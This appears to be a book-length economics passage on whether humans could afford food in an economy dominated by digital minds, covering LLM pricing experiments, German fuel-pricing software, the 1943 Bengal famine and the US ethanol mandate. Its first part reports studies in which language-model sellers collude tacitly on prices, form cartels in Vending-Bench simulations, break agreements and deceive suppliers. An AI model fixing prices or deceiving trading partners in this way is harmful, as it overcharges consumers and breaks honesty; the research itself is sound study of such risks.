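Pricing programs seem less able to keep prices up when they sell identical goods. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired seven learning algorithms in every combination for ten million periods each. One algorithm, UCB, gives extra weight to prices it has rarely tried, and two copies of it kept prices near the highest that buyers would pay. In 20 of the 21 markets without UCB, prices ended up close to cost.

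### Language models as sellers

A language model such as GPT-4 doesn't need millions of practice rounds, because it has already learned about business from its training text. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 sellers in the kind of market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each unit cost $1 to make. The two products differed slightly, and some customers would pay a little extra for their favorite, so two firms that each maximized their immediate profit would charge $1.47 rather than $1. A single owner of both would charge $1.92.

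In each of 300 periods, the models received up to 100 periods of past prices and their own sales and profits, along with notes they had written to themselves in the previous period. They couldn't send messages, and nobody told them to cooperate or that the competitor was a computer. Both versions of the prompt instructed them to maximize long-run profit. One version then told them not to do anything that undermined profitability, and the other reminded them that a lower price usually sells more. Fish and colleagues ran each version 21 times.

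Both versions led to prices above $1.47. With the reminder about lower prices, the average over the last 50 periods was $1.69. With the other ending, prices were substantially higher and profits came close to those of a monopoly. The reminder added no new information, since the models in both groups answered in all 40 trials that lower prices sell more. It seems to have changed which facts influenced their prices.

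Fish and colleagues also tested whether the models were trying to avoid a price war. They restarted a finished run from an early period, after replacing a model's notes with a sentence about the danger of price wars. The model then set a substantially higher price. This is better evidence than the notes alone, which might not reflect why a model chose a price.

In February 2026 they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the ending about profitability. The average price was $1.79, 22% above the competitive price, although the median run was lower, at $1.72. After two years of progress in AI, the tendency to price above the competitive level remained, but it was still only partial.

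Sellers can also avoid competition by selling different things. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models chose how much of two goods to supply and divided the goods between themselves without communicating. If two food companies did the same, one could become the only seller of wheat and the other the only seller of rice. Humans could still switch between wheat and rice, but they would have no such option if the sellers divided food and water.

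In all of the markets that Fish and colleagues studied, some customers preferred one brand. Bichler and colleagues also tested language models in a market with identical goods, where the cheapest seller takes every customer. Staple foods probably resemble this market more closely. The result depended on what information the models received:

- Some models chose a new price every period after seeing a full list of past prices, including their rival's. Buyers kept only 15% of the total gains from trade, which means that the average price was 85% of the way from cost to the most that buyers would pay.
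- Others saw only a summary of their own results, and updated their pricing plan once every 25 or 50 periods. Buyers kept 95%.

Bertrand's undercutting therefore worked almost perfectly in one arrangement and hardly at all in the other. But hiding rivals' prices doesn't always help buyers. Bichler and colleagues also paired a model of each kind, with updates now in every period. The one that couldn't see its rival's price still learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable.

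### More sellers, mixed models and new instructions

Keppo and colleagues varied the number of sellers in a market with the same demand as in Fish and colleagues' study. Each seller was a copy of an open DeepSeek model instructed to value future profit. The researchers ran each market ten times, for up to 1,000 periods.

They compared every result with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. By that measure, four sellers overcharged by 11% and five by only 3%. But the competitive price should be lower than $1.47 when there are more than two sellers. The comparison below uses the competitive price for each number of sellers, calculated from the same demand equation.

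| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price for that number | Monopoly price | Excess over the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | $1.92 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | $2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | $2.05 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | $2.10 | 15% |

Three sellers charged exactly what a monopolist would. Collusion weakened with four and five sellers, but the five still charged 15% more than competing sellers would. That figure uses the lowest price in the final period, because the five never settled on a stable price.

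Differences between sellers also lowered prices. When Keppo and colleagues paired a patient model with one set to maximize only immediate profit, the price was 10% above the competitive level instead of 22%. When only one model could see its rival's past prices, the price was 7% above that level. When a language model was paired with a Q-learning program, it was 2% to 8% above. But pairing a large DeepSeek model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the smaller one learned to follow the larger one's price.

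Lee tested the cheapest model from each of several companies in markets with four sellers, running each combination 20 times for 200 periods. Four sellers using the same Claude model captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would earn over competing firms. Four Gemini sellers captured 72% and four DeepSeek sellers 24%. Four GPT sellers captured none of it, but buyers did not benefit, because these sellers' prices drifted above even the monopoly level.

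Mixing the companies' models didn't reduce collusion on average. Only a market with one seller from each company was significantly less collusive than the average market of four identical models. In mixed markets, Gemini tended to set the highest price, and DeepSeek and Claude earned more by charging a few cents less. Gemini responded to only about one in five new price cuts. A cartel can therefore survive some cheating if the price cuts are small.

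Instructions can have a much larger effect. Keppo and colleagues repeated some of their tests with GPT-5-mini, running each five times. Two patient sellers charged an average of $2.31, well above the monopoly price. When they were also told to avoid collusion, they charged $1.04, four cents above cost. But firms that profit from high prices have little reason to add such an instruction, and a regulator might struggle to check whether they had.

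A vaguer warning had a smaller effect. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) told two DeepSeek sellers that somebody was monitoring the market, and the average price fell from $1.73 to $1.58. Secretly deducting damages from the profits of sellers who overcharged lowered it to $1.51. Adding a third seller that picked random prices around $1.47 lowered it the most, to $1.33, which was below the new market's competitive price of $1.38. Garra ran each version only seven times, so these numbers are rough.

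Keppo and colleagues also increased the number of sellers from two to three, and the price rose from $1.80 to $2.00. Their third seller was another patient language model, while Garra's newcomer couldn't join the collusion. So a new food supplier would help humans much more if it tried to win customers from the others than if it matched the going price.

### Simulated vending machines

The experiments so far let sellers influence one another only through prices. Digital companies could presumably also write to each other, as the models do in tests by Andon Labs, a company that studies how AI systems run businesses. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a vending machine for a simulated year and tries to end with as much money as possible. A competitive version puts several models' machines at the same location. Futurism reports that a Claude model formed a cartel in this version, raised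 the price of bottled water to $3 and congratulated itself on its "pricing coordination".

A price-fixing agreement held up less well in a July 2026 test. Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 could email each other under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). In a TechCrunch summary that Reece (2026) quotes, all three bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol immediately charged $2.14. It gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin for a chance to win all the customers, as Bertrand's model predicts.

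Direct messages also led to price fixing in *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a forum post about auctions with three buyers and three sellers. All the models tested used the messages to agree on minimum prices and enforce them over eight rounds.

Collusion in these tests varies from one model version to the next. Claude Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less than earlier versions, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, a newer Claude model formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. But none of the three models in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) colluded in four competitive games, although all three deceived their suppliers. GPT-6 Sol won three of those games, so a model can win without colluding.

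This variation makes it hard to predict what a digital majority would do. Developers may be able to train models not to fix prices. But a model that behaves well because its developer worried about human customers and courts might behave differently when nearly all customers and judges are digital.

### German gas stations

Software already sets the price of gasoline, which many people can hardly do without. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied gas stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Because they didn't know which stations had bought it, they looked for stations whose pricing behavior suddenly changed, and found that most of these changes happened around the time the software spread.

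Stations that buy the software may differ from those that don't in other ways, such as having better managers or falling sales. To separate the software's effect from these differences, the researchers used decisions by the brand's headquarters to predict whether a station would adopt the software.

Assad's working paper on the study reports that margins rose by 9% on average, but only at stations with local competitors. Stations with no rival nearby could presumably already set prices without competitive pressure. In places with exactly two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both did. This suggests that the software weakened competition, since software that only helped a station understand its customers should also have raised margins for a lone adopter or a local monopolist.

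A 28% rise in the margin is much smaller than a 28% rise in the price. If a station that keeps 10 cents of a $1.50 sale raised its margin by 28%, it would keep 12.8 cents, and the driver would pay about 2% more. German stations have to report their price changes to a public database, so rivals can respond to a price cut almost immediately. That makes Germany a favorable place for collusion, at least by the condition above.

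### Reasons a food cartel might fail

None of these experiments had more than five sellers, and most had two, far fewer than the eighty or so that human spending might support. At 5% interest, even eighty sellers meet the condition for keeping a high price if they respond to a cut within three months. But each would have to expect the other 79 to hold the price and to join in punishing any seller that cut it. Five copies of a DeepSeek model, with the same patience and instructions, didn't reach a stable price in 1,000 periods.

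Most of the simulations also fix the number of sellers at the start. In the reference economy, a cartel that charged every human $12,000 would make $88 trillion a year, which would attract many newcomers. If they undercut the cartel, the price would fall towards cost. If they matched its price instead, humans would go on paying $12,000, and entry would stop only when about 8,800 suppliers, each with fixed costs of $10 billion a year, had spent the profit on unnecessary warehouses.

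Any member can also gain by defecting, as Sol did. Bichler and colleagues matched a language model that kept its price high against a simple learning program, which undercut it slightly and earned 71% of the profit. After about 200 periods the language model stopped keeping its price high, and both prices fell sharply. A language model in a market with such a program would eventually have to compete, unless it could persuade the program's owner to replace it.

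Human buyers could use long contracts to make undercutting a collusive price more tempting. In most of these experiments, simulated customers choose again every period. If all humans bought necessities together through a single auction for a ten-year contract, a seller who undercut its rivals would win ten years of sales before they could respond, instead of one second's worth. At 5% interest, the discount factor for ten years is 0.61, which is high enough for two sellers to collude but not for three. With a fifteen-year contract it falls to 0.48, and even two sellers would do better to undercut. Humans would need a way to enforce the contract, and a winner able to supply everyone.

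### The cost to a human

The table applies the experimental results to a human who would pay $1,000 a year for necessities under competition.

| Result | Increase in price | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Five sellers, Keppo and colleagues | 15% | $150 |
| Two GPT-5.2 sellers, Fish and colleagues | 22% | $220 |
| Four sellers, Keppo and colleagues | 23% | $230 |
| Three sellers, Keppo and colleagues | 46% | $460 |

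An increase like the one in the German result would cost much less. If suppliers normally earned a margin of $100 a year on these goods, a 28% increase in that margin would add $28 a year.

For two to five sellers, the evidence supports a price increase of roughly 15% to 50%. The average human would lose between 1% and 4% of a year's income. The largest loss in the table, $460, is 0.18% of the average human's $250,000 in assets. Losing that share every year for a century would reduce human wealth relative to the majority's by about 17%, compared with 63% for the 1% drain in the section on ems. A human with only $1,250 a year could survive a 15% increase, but after a 46% increase could buy only 86% of the bare minimum.

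These figures could be too low, because customers in those markets could choose to buy nothing, so even a monopolist would charge only about twice the cost. Humans can't stop buying food, so a successful food cartel could charge far more. In the market with identical goods, the language models that saw each other's prices raised them 85% of the way from cost to the buyers' limit. For a human with $12,500, that would mean paying $10,775 for necessities that cost the sellers $1,000.

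This extrapolation is much less certain because the limit in the experiment was about three times the competitive price, and here it is more than twelve times. A higher price would attract more new sellers and give each colluding seller a stronger reason to secretly sell more. With dozens of independent suppliers and open entry, an increase of 15% or less seems more likely than a tenfold one. But if two or three suppliers controlled the market, could see each other's prices and kept everyone else out, humans would have little reason, based on these experiments, to expect a low price.

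## Bengal in 1943: food priced out of reach by other people's demand

The price of rice in Bengal rose fivefold between December 1941 and August 1943, although there were far too many rice growers for a cartel to raise prices on purpose. Bengal was then a province of British India with about 60 million people, and is now divided between India and Bangladesh. Most of the people who starved lived in the countryside and could no longer afford rice, although hardly anyone had set out to take anything from them. Their deaths are evidence against the idea that people are safe as long as nobody gains by squeezing them.

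In October 1943 the British minister responsible for India told Parliament that about 1,000 people a week were dying. The official Famine Inquiry Commission later put the total at about 1.5 million deaths, which implies roughly 38,000 a week in the second half of 1943. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen allowed for unregistered deaths and for epidemics that outlasted the hunger by years, and estimated around 3 million deaths. Other estimates range from 800,000 to 3.8 million.

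### What a day's work could buy

Sen's explanation starts from *entitlement*, meaning everything a person can legally obtain through ownership, farming, work, trade or claims on the state. The term doesn't imply anything about what people deserve. A farmer can eat the rice from his own field, but a barber has to exchange haircuts for rice, and may starve even when the shops have plenty if a haircut buys too little.

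By Sen's figures, the rice supply in 1943 was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and 13% higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. But Japan had conquered Burma in 1942, and Bengal had become a base for the war. The government spent heavily on soldiers, airfields and factories, and paid for much of this by printing money. In Calcutta, employers and the government guaranteed food to more than a million workers and their dependants. From March 1943 officials bought rice in the countryside at market prices to supply the city, which pushed rural prices up further.

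Farm laborers got little of the new money. Sen compared wage records from two farms in Birbhum district with local rice prices. The table sets all three figures at 100 in December 1941.

| | Price of rice | Daily farm wage | Rice that a day's wage could buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1941 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| December 1942 | 179 | 119 | 66 |
| March 1943 | 271 | 119 | 44 |
| May 1943 | 557 | 135 | 24 |
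| August 1943 | 536 | 168 | 31 |
| January 1944 | 257 | 168 | 65 |

A laborer who had work in May 1943 earned a third more money than before and could buy a quarter as much rice.

The laborers' poverty spread to people who had sold them things. Hungry people buy less fish, so by May a given weight of fish bought only 27% as much rice in Birbhum as in December 1941. The price of a haircut bought 18% as much. Fish also became harder to catch, because the army removed larger boats from the rivers so that Japanese invaders couldn't use them.

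A survey of 386 villages found that between January 1943 and May 1944, 1.3% of families who farmed their own or rented land became destitute, compared with 4.6% of farm laborers' families and 9.6% of fishing families. Some of the farming families were sharecroppers, who owned no land and were often as poor as laborers in normal years. But they received a share of the crop, which they could eat whatever the market price of rice.

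### A valley with a fixed harvest

One group's higher income can leave another hungry. Suppose a valley grows 200 sacks of grain a year and imports none. A hundred laborers and a hundred mechanics live there, and each spends 10 coins a year on grain. Together they spend 2,000 coins on 200 sacks, so a sack costs 10 coins and each person gets one.

An army workshop then doubles the mechanics' pay, and they spend twice as much on grain. Total spending rises to 3,000 coins, so the price rises to 15 coins a sack. Each mechanic now gets 20 / 15 = 1.33 sacks, and each laborer gets 10 / 15 = 0.67. The laborers earn as much as before but get a third less food. The extra 1,000 coins are a scarcity rent that goes to whoever owns the fields, even though no sellers colluded.

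If the mechanics' income grows by a factor of g, each laborer gets 2 / (1 + g) sacks, or 0.4 of a sack when the mechanics earn four times as much as before.

But the mechanics might not want to eat a third more grain. The economist Peter Bowbrick raises this objection to Sen's account of Bengal in *Professor Sen's explanations examined*. He calculates that if 10% of the population had become rich enough to eat 17 ounces of cereals a day instead of 14, total demand would have risen by only 1.8%. The objection is strong against the first version of the example, but much weaker if the harvest also fails.

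| Grain each laborer gets | Mechanics' pay unchanged | Mechanics' pay doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest of 200 sacks | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Harvest of 150 sacks | 0.75 | 0.50 |

In the bottom right corner the price is 20 coins, and each mechanic buys one sack, the same as before the war, so the laborers bear the whole shortage. If a person needs 0.6 of a sack to survive, the laborers would live through either the bad harvest or the mechanics' pay rise alone, but not both together.

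### How bad the harvest was

Sen's critics think Bengal's rice shortage was much larger than he claims. A cyclone struck the coast in October 1942, and a fungus called brown spot attacked the crop just before harvest. In February 1943 the provincial agriculture minister estimated production at 6.9 million tons, against a need of 9.3 million. A leading rice merchant put the shortage at one million tons, after counting stocks from earlier years and the next autumn's crop.

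In a 2011 exchange in the New York Review of Books, the historian Mark Tauger argued that Sen had treated crop forecasts as measured harvests. He cited plant scientists who found that no common variety of rice could resist this strain of the fungus, and that the weather had helped it spread all over Bengal. Sen replied that he had used the Commission's corrected figures, and that the scientists had harvest data from only two research stations in a province of 27 districts.

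Data from two stations can't give a total for Bengal. But the Commission mainly corrected the planted area, and its yields per acre still came from officials' estimates of how the crop compared with a normal one. If those officials underestimated the damage from the fungus, correcting the area didn't fix that mistake.

The size of the price rise also suggests causes beyond a 5% shortfall and extra demand from war workers. If a 1% rise in the price of rice reduces purchases by 0.1%, a 5% fall in supply and Bowbrick's 1.8% rise in demand would roughly double the price. A fivefold rise would require supply to be about 15% below what people wanted to buy at the old price. Inflation explains some of the difference, since printing money raised other prices too. The rest could come from a worse harvest or from people holding rice back.

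Sen gives hoarding a large role from the spring of 1943, when traders and frightened families held on to rice because they expected it to cost more later. In *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’* (2010), the economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda finds little evidence of large hoards. In August 1943, 2,850 officers searched homes and shops in Calcutta and neighboring Howrah for two days, and the government admitted in an internal memorandum that they had found practically no hoards. Ó Gráda adds that if traders had been holding huge stocks, the price should have collapsed when they finally sold them, but in early 1944 it was still about as high, after inflation, as two years before. This evidence makes a serious crop failure more likely, though it doesn't establish how large it was.

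### Ships and borders

A bad harvest limits the food supply only if nobody brings in more. The Wire, an Indian news site, contrasts 1943 with a food crisis in 1873–74 that affected some 25 million people. Few of them died, The Wire reports, because Richard Temple, the lieutenant governor of Bengal, imported rice from Burma and handed out food and money.

Japan held Burma in 1943, but there was food elsewhere. In early June a maund of rice (about 82 pounds) cost 30 rupees in one Bengal market, 18 in neighboring Bihar and 6 in Sind, on the other side of India. Traders would normally have taken rice to where it sold for the most, but provincial governments restricted exports to protect their own consumers. Under an official plan, other provinces were to send Bengal 370,000 tons in a year. According to Ó Gráda, 44,000 tons had arrived after seven months.

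Britain's war cabinet had ships but needed them for military operations. In July it offered 100,000 tons of Iraqi barley and no more than 50,000 tons of Australian wheat, and in September it refused to divert ships to carry grain before the next Indian harvest. Ó Gráda calls the famine "the product of wartime priorities". Madhusree Mukerjee, who wrote a book about Churchill's part in the famine, argues that he and his cabinet ignored the suffering in Bengal and made it worse.

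An article in The Telegraph (2018), an Indian newspaper, attributes the famine to the way Britain paid for the war. When prices rise faster than wages, poor people have to consume less, which leaves more for the army. On this view, their hunger was part of how the policy worked, so the government gained from it and Bengal is an imperfect example of harm without a motive. Still, a soldier or factory worker who bought rice would have been just as well off if the poor had eaten too.

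Sen's claim that Bengal had nearly enough rice now looks doubtful. His explanation of who starved is much more convincing, because even a 25% shortage of rice doesn't explain why Calcutta's workers ate while farm laborers died. Bowbrick considers Sen's account of Bengal refuted, but in a later paper, *Toxic Famine Research And how it suppresses its critics*, he accepts that new demand from an army or a booming industry can cause a famine. As the valley example suggests, growing demand from richer buyers can make a survivable shortage deadly for people whose incomes don't keep up with prices.

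### If the richer buyers don't eat

Like Bengal's laborers, the humans in the reference economy would share a market with buyers whose incomes grow faster than their own. If digital minds ate rice and the world's harvest stayed at its present size, humans would fare far worse than the laborers did. With 0.1% of all income, and spending the same share of it on food as the digital minds, humans would get 0.1% of the harvest, enough for about eight million people out of eight billion.

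Digital minds don't eat rice, so they compete with humans for food only through the land, water and energy that produce it, as fuel makers do when they buy corn. Humans remain the main customers for whatever farmers grow. But Bowbrick's point that a mechanic can eat only so much grain, however rich he becomes, doesn't limit digital demand, because the owner of a data center can keep buying fields as long as the next one is profitable.

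Humans would also own assets, which most of Bengal's laborers didn't. Sen uses the term *trade-independent security* for the ability to survive on what one owns and grows, without any trade. A peasant with enough land has it, but an industrialist doesn't unless he happens to keep a large stock of food. A human who owned a farm would be in the peasant's position, while one who owned only shares would depend on how much food the dividends could buy.

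Dividends could rise with the economy, while Bengal's farm wages followed custom and had hardly needed to change for decades because prices had been stable. A human living on bonds or a pension fixed in dollars would be more like a Bengal laborer. They could be comfortable for years and then go hungry within months if food prices rose as fast as they did in Calcutta, where the price of rice nearly tripled between December 1942 and August 1943.

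Selling assets helped many Bengali families less than they might have expected. People in Bengal made 1.7 million land transfers in 1943, and 23% of families in one survey had to sell or mortgage at least some of their rice land. Ó Gráda reports land prices of 150 to 200 rupees in 1939 and 175 to 352 rupees in four areas in 1943. The money from selling a plot for 175 rupees would have bought about 25 maunds of rice at the December 1941 price, but fewer than five in August 1943. Small farmers were selling at the same time as their neighbors, and few people nearby had cash to spare. Humans who sold shares in a digital economy would have ten trillion potential buyers who weren't hungry, so they would probably get a much better price.

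Giving money to hungry people might work better in the reference economy too. In the valley, suppose every laborer receives 5 extra coins after the mechanics' pay doubles. Each laborer could then afford a full sack at 15 coins, but total spending rises to 3,500 coins and the price to 17.5, so each gets only 0.86 of a sack. Thomas Malthus described this effect in 1800, when English parishes were helping the poor buy expensive wheat. Humans in the reference economy have so little of the total income that doubling their income would add only 0.1% to total spending. If digital buyers set the price of land, the extra money would hardly change that price, and humans could use nearly all of the gift to buy more food.

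The remaining kind of entitlement is a claim on the state. Calcutta's workers had one because the war effort needed them, but the humans in the reference economy do no work that anyone needs. Rural people had a formal claim under the Famine Code, which since 1883 had required officials to organize relief once the government declared a famine, but in 1943 the government never declared one. The governor of Bengal explained that "we simply have not the food to give the prescribed ration". Police upheld the law of property by protecting well-stocked shops while people died outside. A digital parliament could also promise every human a ration, but it would need to keep enough grain in store, or enough land under crops, to supply it.

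## The US ethanol mandate: fuel and food compete for the same land

Cars, like digital minds, don't eat corn, but they can run on fuel made from it. US distilleries turn corn into ethanol, which fuel companies mix into gasoline. *Commodity Storage and the Market Effects of Biofuel Policies* (Carter, Rausser and Smith, 2017) describes how the law helped make this a large industry. In 2005 Congress required fuel companies to use 4 billion gallons of ethanol in 2006, rising to 7.5 billion a year by 2012. In December 2007 it roughly doubled the mandate and let corn ethanol supply up to 15 billion gallons a year from 2015.

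The share of the US corn crop used for ethanol rose from 12.4% in the 2004/05 crop year to 38.5% in 2010/11, according to *Biofuels, Binding Constraints and Agricultural Commodity Price Volatility* (Abbott, 2013). The US Department of Agriculture's latest forecast is that distilleries will use 5.65 billion of the 15.9 billion bushels from the 2026 harvest, or about 36% (AgriNews, *USDA projects tighter crop ending stocks*, 2026). Even a third of the crop takes up as much land as all the corn in Iowa and Minnesota (Hill, 2022).

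Supporters of the mandate wanted less imported oil, lower emissions and a bigger market for corn. Farmers hoped for a higher price, but nobody passed the law to take money from people who eat tortillas.

### Tortillas in Mexico

Corn cost about $2 a bushel in 2006 and almost $8 at its peak in 2008. In January 2007, tens of thousands of people marched in Mexico City to protest the price of tortillas, the staple food of poor Mexicans. The government had already persuaded large producers and retailers to cap the price at 8.50 pesos a kilogram, but many small shops charged more.

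Ethanol's part in this is hard to isolate. Mexicans make most of their tortillas from white corn grown in Mexico, while the United States mainly exports yellow corn for animal feed. When yellow corn became expensive, Mexican livestock farmers had a reason to buy white corn instead. But critics also blamed hoarding and the few companies that dominated the trade.

The marches also came eleven months before Congress expanded the mandate, but the ethanol plants under construction at the start of 2007 had more capacity than the whole industry had used the year before. Carter and colleagues estimate that companies began storing extra corn in the fall of 2006 to prepare for the boom. Storing corn for future ethanol production leaves less for food now, so food prices can rise before the new demand arrives.

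### Learning from bad weather

A long drought in Australia, rising meat consumption in Asia and a weak dollar also contributed to the price rise. Roberts and Schlenker estimated ethanol's part in *Identifying Supply and Demand Elasticities of Agricultural Commodities* (2013). To do this, they needed the price elasticity of demand for staple food and the elasticity of supply, which is the percentage by which farmers increase production when the price rises by 1%.

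Simply comparing prices with harvests can give the wrong answer about how farmers respond to prices. In 2004, farmers found a fungus called soybean rust in the United States, and some planted corn the next season instead of soybeans. The expected price of soybeans rose because farmers were planting fewer of them. Someone who looked only at the figures might conclude that farmers ignore prices.

Roberts and Schlenker used the weather to avoid this mistake. They added up the calories in the world's corn, wheat, rice and soybeans, which provide about 75% of the calories in world food production. For each crop and country, they estimated the trend in yields since 1961 and treated departures from it as mostly due to weather. A drought shrinks the harvest without changing how much food people want at a given price, so they could estimate the elasticity of demand from the changes in price and consumption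 that followed.

"Identifying Supply and Demand Elasticities of Agricultural Commodities" estimates the elasticity of supply from the harvest in the year after a drought. A drought leaves less grain in storage, which raises the price traders expect for the next crop, and farmers see that price before they plant. The drought has little other effect on the next harvest, so any extra production is probably a response to the price.

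They found that when the price of staple calories rises 1%, people consume about 0.05% less and farmers produce about 0.10% more. In an earlier version of the study, the estimated elasticities ranged from 0.028 to 0.067 for demand and from 0.086 to 0.114 for supply, depending on the statistical method, according to Berry, Roberts and Schlenker's *Identifying Agricultural Demand and Supply Elasticities* (2012). People therefore cut back on staple calories even less readily than on housing, which had the lowest elasticity in the opening section.

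The estimated price increase depends heavily on the method. In Roberts and Schlenker's 2010 working paper on the same question, estimates that didn't use the weather in this way made farmers and consumers seem so unresponsive to price that ethanol would have raised food prices by almost 200%.

### Dividing 5% by 0.15

The mandate for 2009 required about 5% of the world's staple calories, to replace about 8% of the gasoline that Americans used. The price had to rise until extra production and reduced consumption together made up the 5%. A price rise of x% brings 0.10x% more production and 0.05x% less consumption, so

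x = 5 / (0.10 + 0.05) ≈ 33

In general, the percentage rise in price is roughly the added demand divided by the sum of the two elasticities.

The 33% estimate overstates ethanol's effect because distilleries use mainly the starch in corn and sell the rest as animal feed. If a third of the calories return to the food supply this way, the net loss is 3.3% and the price rises by about 22%. Roberts and Schlenker, using slightly different elasticities, estimate 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from 14% to 35%. The interval extends further above the estimate than below it because the rule divides by the sum of the two elasticities, which is small and uncertain. If that sum is 0.10 instead of 0.15, the 33% becomes 50%, but if it is 0.20, the 33% falls only to 25%.

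In this model, about two thirds of the calories for ethanol come from new production, and the rest come from people consuming less. Berry and colleagues calculate that the lost consumption would feed 132 million people for a year. That figure includes calories that would have gone to cattle, so it isn't a count of people who go hungry. The model also treats the world as a single market and leaves out export bans like those that kept cheaper rice out of Bengal in 1943.

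### Other estimates and newly plowed land

Carter and colleagues estimate that the 2007 expansion of the mandate raised the long-run price of corn by 31%, with a 90% confidence interval from 5% to 95%. They also cite a much lower figure from Hausman, Auffhammer and Berck, who found that shifting US land to corn for ethanol added 24 cents a bushel, or less than 10%, to the price in 2007. Roberts and Tran (2012) attribute between 11% and 30% of the rise in food prices from 2005 to 2011 to the mandate. These figures are shares of the increase, not percentage increases in price.

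Carter and colleagues' figure is high partly because they separate lasting changes in demand from temporary ones. Stored grain can cover one bad summer, but it can't keep supplying a distillery that buys extra corn every year. A data center on a former wheat field would also reduce the harvest every year, so the estimates for lasting demand are the better guide to a digital economy.

*Environmental outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard* (Lark, Hendricks and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the mandate raised corn prices by 30% and the prices of other crops by 20%. Other crops became more expensive partly because farmers could grow corn on the same fields. The paper also finds that the mandate expanded the area of US corn by 8.7% and total cropland by 2.4%, or about 5 million acres, between 2008 and 2016. Few people expected cropland to expand, because it had been shrinking in the US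 for thirty years. In *At bioenergy crossroads, should corn ethanol be left in the rear view?*, published by the bioenergy research center GLBRC, Tyler Lark recalls that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had predicted very little change in land use.

In *Comments on “Environmental Outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard”*, Taheripour, Mueller and colleagues (2022) challenged the study, objecting among other things that demand for ethanol grew for many reasons besides the mandate, including high oil prices. This objection matters a lot for deciding whether to repeal the law, but less for judging how a digital economy would affect food prices, because a distillery that buys corn for profit raises its price as much as one that buys the same amount to meet a legal quota.

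### If there were no more land to plow

The price would have risen much further if farmers hadn't been able to plant more land. Berry and colleagues found that farmers did this when prices rose, but found no significant increase in fertilizer use. In the United States, much of the extra land had been idle because the government paid farmers not to plant it.

If production couldn't increase at all, people would have to give up the whole 5%. At an elasticity of 0.05, consumption falls that much only when the price is 0.95^(−1/0.05), or 2.8, times as high. The rule gives a smaller rise of 5 / 0.05 = 100%, or a doubling, because it is accurate only for small changes.

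The table applies the same elasticities to larger crop losses, whether machines buy the crops or take the land they would have grown on. The extra cost is for a human who lives on raw grain and soybeans. Berry and colleagues put the cost of that diet, at 2,000 calories a day, at $77 a year in 2010.

| Share of staple harvest lost | Price if farmers can expand | Extra cost per human | Price if they can't | Extra cost per human |
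|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4 times | $30 | 2.8 times | $140 |
| 10% | 1.9 times | $70 | 8.2 times | $560 |
| 20% | 3.6 times | $200 | 87 times | $6,600 |

A human in the reference economy with only $1,250 a year has $250 to spare after buying necessities. That covers all three increases if farmers can expand, but only the smallest if they can't. The average human, with $12,500, could pay even the $6,600.

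The 87-fold increase is unreliable as a forecast because the elasticities come from years when the world's harvest was within a few percent of its trend. Farm animals eat much of the world's corn and soybeans, and at such prices most people would give up meat long before bread, leaving more grain for people to eat. But if wealthy humans kept eating meat, they could price poorer humans out of grain, as people with rising incomes did in Bengal.

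Berry and colleagues report that US farmland prices rose almost in proportion to crop prices, so landowners collected a large scarcity rent. If machines bid up the price of farmland, humans will pay more for food, and those who own farmland will also gain from its higher price, but those who own only bonds will not.

Farmers can also grow more per acre, given time. The US harvested 11.1 billion bushels of corn in 2005, of which about 9.5 billion remained after ethanol. *Feed Outlook* (Bond, Ramsey and Huang, 2026) reports a record 17.0 billion bushels for the 2025 crop, which leaves about 11.5 billion after ethanol. Over those twenty years, better yields and extra planting more than replaced the corn used for ethanol, although the world's population grew about as fast as the remaining supply. If machines' demand for land doubled every year, farmers wouldn't have twenty years to catch up.

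### From the gas pump to the bakery

Ethanol also connects the price of food to the price of energy. A bushel of corn makes about 2.8 gallons of ethanol, and each gallon contains 65% as much energy as a gallon of gasoline. If gasoline rises by $1 a gallon, a bushel becomes worth up to $1.82 more to a distillery (2.8 × 0.65). That is about 40% of the $4.60 that the Department of Agriculture expects farmers to receive for a bushel this season.

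A farmer won't sell corn to a tortilla maker for less than a distillery offers. A neighbor who grows wheat may switch to corn unless the price of wheat rises too, so bakers pay more because of a change in the oil market. The oil market affects grain prices less when distilleries can't sell any more ethanol. US fuel companies reached that point when ethanol made up about 10% of gasoline, because using more causes technical problems.

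Solar panels on farmland also make energy compete with food for land. If electricity becomes more valuable, a solar company can offer a field's owner a higher rent, and anyone who wants to grow food there has to match it.

### Solar panels instead of corn

Solar power needs much less land than ethanol to produce the same amount of energy. A US solar farm generates very roughly 400,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity per acre each year. An acre of corn produces about 500 gallons of ethanol, which contain about 11,000 kilowatt-hours of energy. Solar power therefore yields about 35 times as much energy per acre, even before subtracting the energy used to grow and distill the corn, which equals much of the energy in the ethanol. Panels also work in deserts and on roofs, which aren't used to grow corn.

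The world's four main staples covered about 1.6 billion acres in 2010. Solar panels on 5% of that land, or 80 million acres, could generate about as much electricity as the world does now. By the rule above, losing this land would raise food prices by about a third, though building in deserts could avoid most of that increase. But if electricity use grew in proportion to output, the reference economy would need 800 times as much electricity. At this efficiency, the panels would need more land than there is on Earth.

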